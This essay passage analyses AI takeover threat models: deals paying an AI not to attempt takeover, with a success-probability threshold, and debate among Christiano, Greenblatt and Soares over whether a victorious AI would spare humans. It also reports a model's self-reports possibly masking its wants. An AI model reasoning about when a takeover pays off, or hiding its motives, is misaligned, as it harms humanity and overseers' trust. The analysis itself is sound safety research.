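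Developers would find the right payment by experiment. They would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99 percent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. If that is all it wants, and being caught would leave it with nothing, it should attempt a takeover only when

P(success) > 0.99 × P(developers keep their promise)

An AI that is 90 percent confident in the promise would need better than an 89 percent chance of success. The promise could therefore prevent a lot of trouble from systems that would probably fail. It does little against an AI that is nearly certain to win, and Redwood Research says the method doesn't scale to AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

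Satisfying an AI's wants could also backfire. If nine tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and one tenth is a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores leaves the wish for power to drive its behavior. Smith's argument has the same weakness if even one of an AI's wants can't be satisfied.

The author tried an early version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations to charity as payment. In one of two attempts the model reluctantly chose a donation, and in the other it declined both options. It generally denied having wants of its own, but its summarised reasoning suggested it thought such wants would be unwelcome, so the denial is weak evidence either way. The author recommends relying on choices with real consequences instead of models' self-reports.

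### Why a very small concern might be enough

Even if AI demand never stops growing, AI might not take everything. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, argued this in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and would spend more to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano argued that even a tiny preference about humans could outweigh such a small gain.

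Greenblatt develops the argument for the case in which AI systems have already taken effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He sees two reasons an AI might be slightly motivated to spare people. It might care about them a little, perhaps because training left it with a messy collection of preferences. Or someone else might make sparing them worthwhile. For example, if the AI expanded for long enough, it could meet aliens willing to trade for living humans.

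The more speculative version of this trade doesn't require the parties to meet. Humans or aliens who kept control of their own AI could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has conquered its world, and reward it if it treats the inhabitants kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have some reason to be kind. A related idea, acausal trade, is that two parties who can't communicate may still cooperate if each can predict how the other reasons.

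How easily an AI could be persuaded to leave humans a share also depends on the shape of its demand. An AI that values energy by the formula v and already holds 10,000 units would lose only about a millionth of the greatest possible value by giving up one of them. Its demand would be insatiable, so it would always want that unit, but a very weak motive could be enough for it to let humans have it.

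### The cost of waiting

How much an AI would lose by sparing humans depends largely on when it does so. Once it owned many galaxies, giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth would be a negligible loss. While it was still growing, it would mainly lose time, because it would have to avoid wrecking the climate or stop to move people somewhere safe.

By a common estimate, a patient AI that wants as many galaxies as possible would lose about one five-billionth of the galaxies it could otherwise reach for each year it delays expanding. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano's guess was also closer to a month than a year.

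Other kinds of AI would lose much more by waiting. The table compares a patient AI with one that values the future 5 percent less for each year of waiting, and with one racing an equal rival. Both racers double in size every six months, and each permanently keeps the share it has when the available space runs out.

| Situation | Loss from a month's delay | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
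| Patient AI with no rivals | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
| AI that discounts the future by 5 percent a year | 0.4% | 5% |
| AI racing an equal rival | 6% | 60% |

Concern for people strong enough to give up a billionth of everything would protect them from the patient AI but would be far too weak in the other two cases. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' head start may be decisive for one AI system even if AI systems as a whole gain nothing from it. Greenblatt likewise makes exceptions for impatient AI and for industrial races in which the competitors can't coordinate. He adds that an AI might never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations.

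Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner would be like the patient AI, which gives up the least by sparing people. His argument that people would die anyway then depends almost entirely on the claim that the AI wouldn't care about them in the right way. Christiano thinks it's fairly likely that an AI would care about people to some degree, but he expects conditions in which acting on that care could mean giving up a lot.

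An AI could also spare people without leaving them their land. Greenblatt notes that an AI with an extremely small concern for humans might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in a shelter. He thinks that preserving Earth would take more resources than this, but still probably less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. A slightly kind AI might well choose whichever option satisfied it with the fewest resources. Humans would then survive without keeping any of the farmland, rivers or ores they now use.

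An AI's slight concern for humans also does little to protect people who obstruct it. Before its position is secure, the AI may kill many people to win or hold power, and Greenblatt guesses that this would kill about a quarter of those who would otherwise survive. This danger comes from a contest over control, so it would exist even if energy and land were unlimited.

### A small share or a small price

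A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a slight share. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, if sparing Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, it would be a bad trade for an AI that valued human survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy, however many galaxies it had left.

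Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of caring that sets aside a fraction of whatever one has. For example, he said, even people who mostly judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. That seems right about people, but the commenter identified a real gap. The fact that humans would need only a small fraction of the AI's resources is reassuring only if the AI thinks in fractions. An AI that values matter in proportion to how much it controls has no reason to, and would value the extra galaxy just as much however vast space is.

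Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But in his reply to Greenblatt, he expects the AI's other preferences to distort that concern, and he doubts that existing people would be the best way to satisfy it. Many human conservationists, given the power, would edit nature to remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that liked having humans around might similarly edit them.

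*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's companion, lists ways a small concern for humans could go wrong even without such distortion. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples rather than predictions, to show that very few ways of caring a little lead to a future people would want.

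These examples are stronger evidence against a good future than against human survival. An AI that wanted people to get what they want and was intelligent enough to run a planet could find out that most people don't want to be edited or killed. Greenblatt thinks respect for the actual preferences of existing beings is a reasonably natural kind of caring, since humans have some of it without having been designed to. Critics answer that humans are a single example and that minds that developed under other conditions may not share the trait. AI systems learn from human writing, which makes the example somewhat more relevant, but nobody knows whether a trait learned that way would last once an AI could revise its own goals.

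Soares is also sceptical about trade. He thinks the sale of stored human minds to aliens is a rather specific outcome to rely on, and that most versions of it involve something people would call death. Another commenter added that some buyers might pay for a free human society, while others might prefer an unaltered copy in storage or an interesting zoo. An AI hoping to sell to as many buyers as possible might scan everyone and wait for offers.

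Greenblatt's estimates leave room for much of this. If AI systems seize power, he guesses that about half of the people then alive would die and that the chance of extinction is about 25 percent. He originally put the chance of at least a slight motivation to spare people at 85 percent. In a later comment he gave a 35 percent chance that the AI systems would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on it. He gave 75 percent for trade providing the motive, if the AI takes such trades seriously and nobody pays more for a different outcome. Treated as independent, the two figures combine to

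1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84%

But he acknowledges they are correlated. If humans, on reflection, wouldn't pay to rescue other humans, both AI kindness and rescue by trade become less likely. The true combined chance should therefore be lower, and the conditions attached to trade lower it further. He has also become more pessimistic about expansion, and now puts the chance that it kills more than half of humanity at about 35 percent.

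All of these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. The two sides disagree much more about whether humans would survive than about how much power they would have. Soares reads Greenblatt as agreeing that a rogue superintelligence would, at best, leave humans in a position like that of zoo animals, keeping their share only as long as the AI or its trading partners wanted them to.
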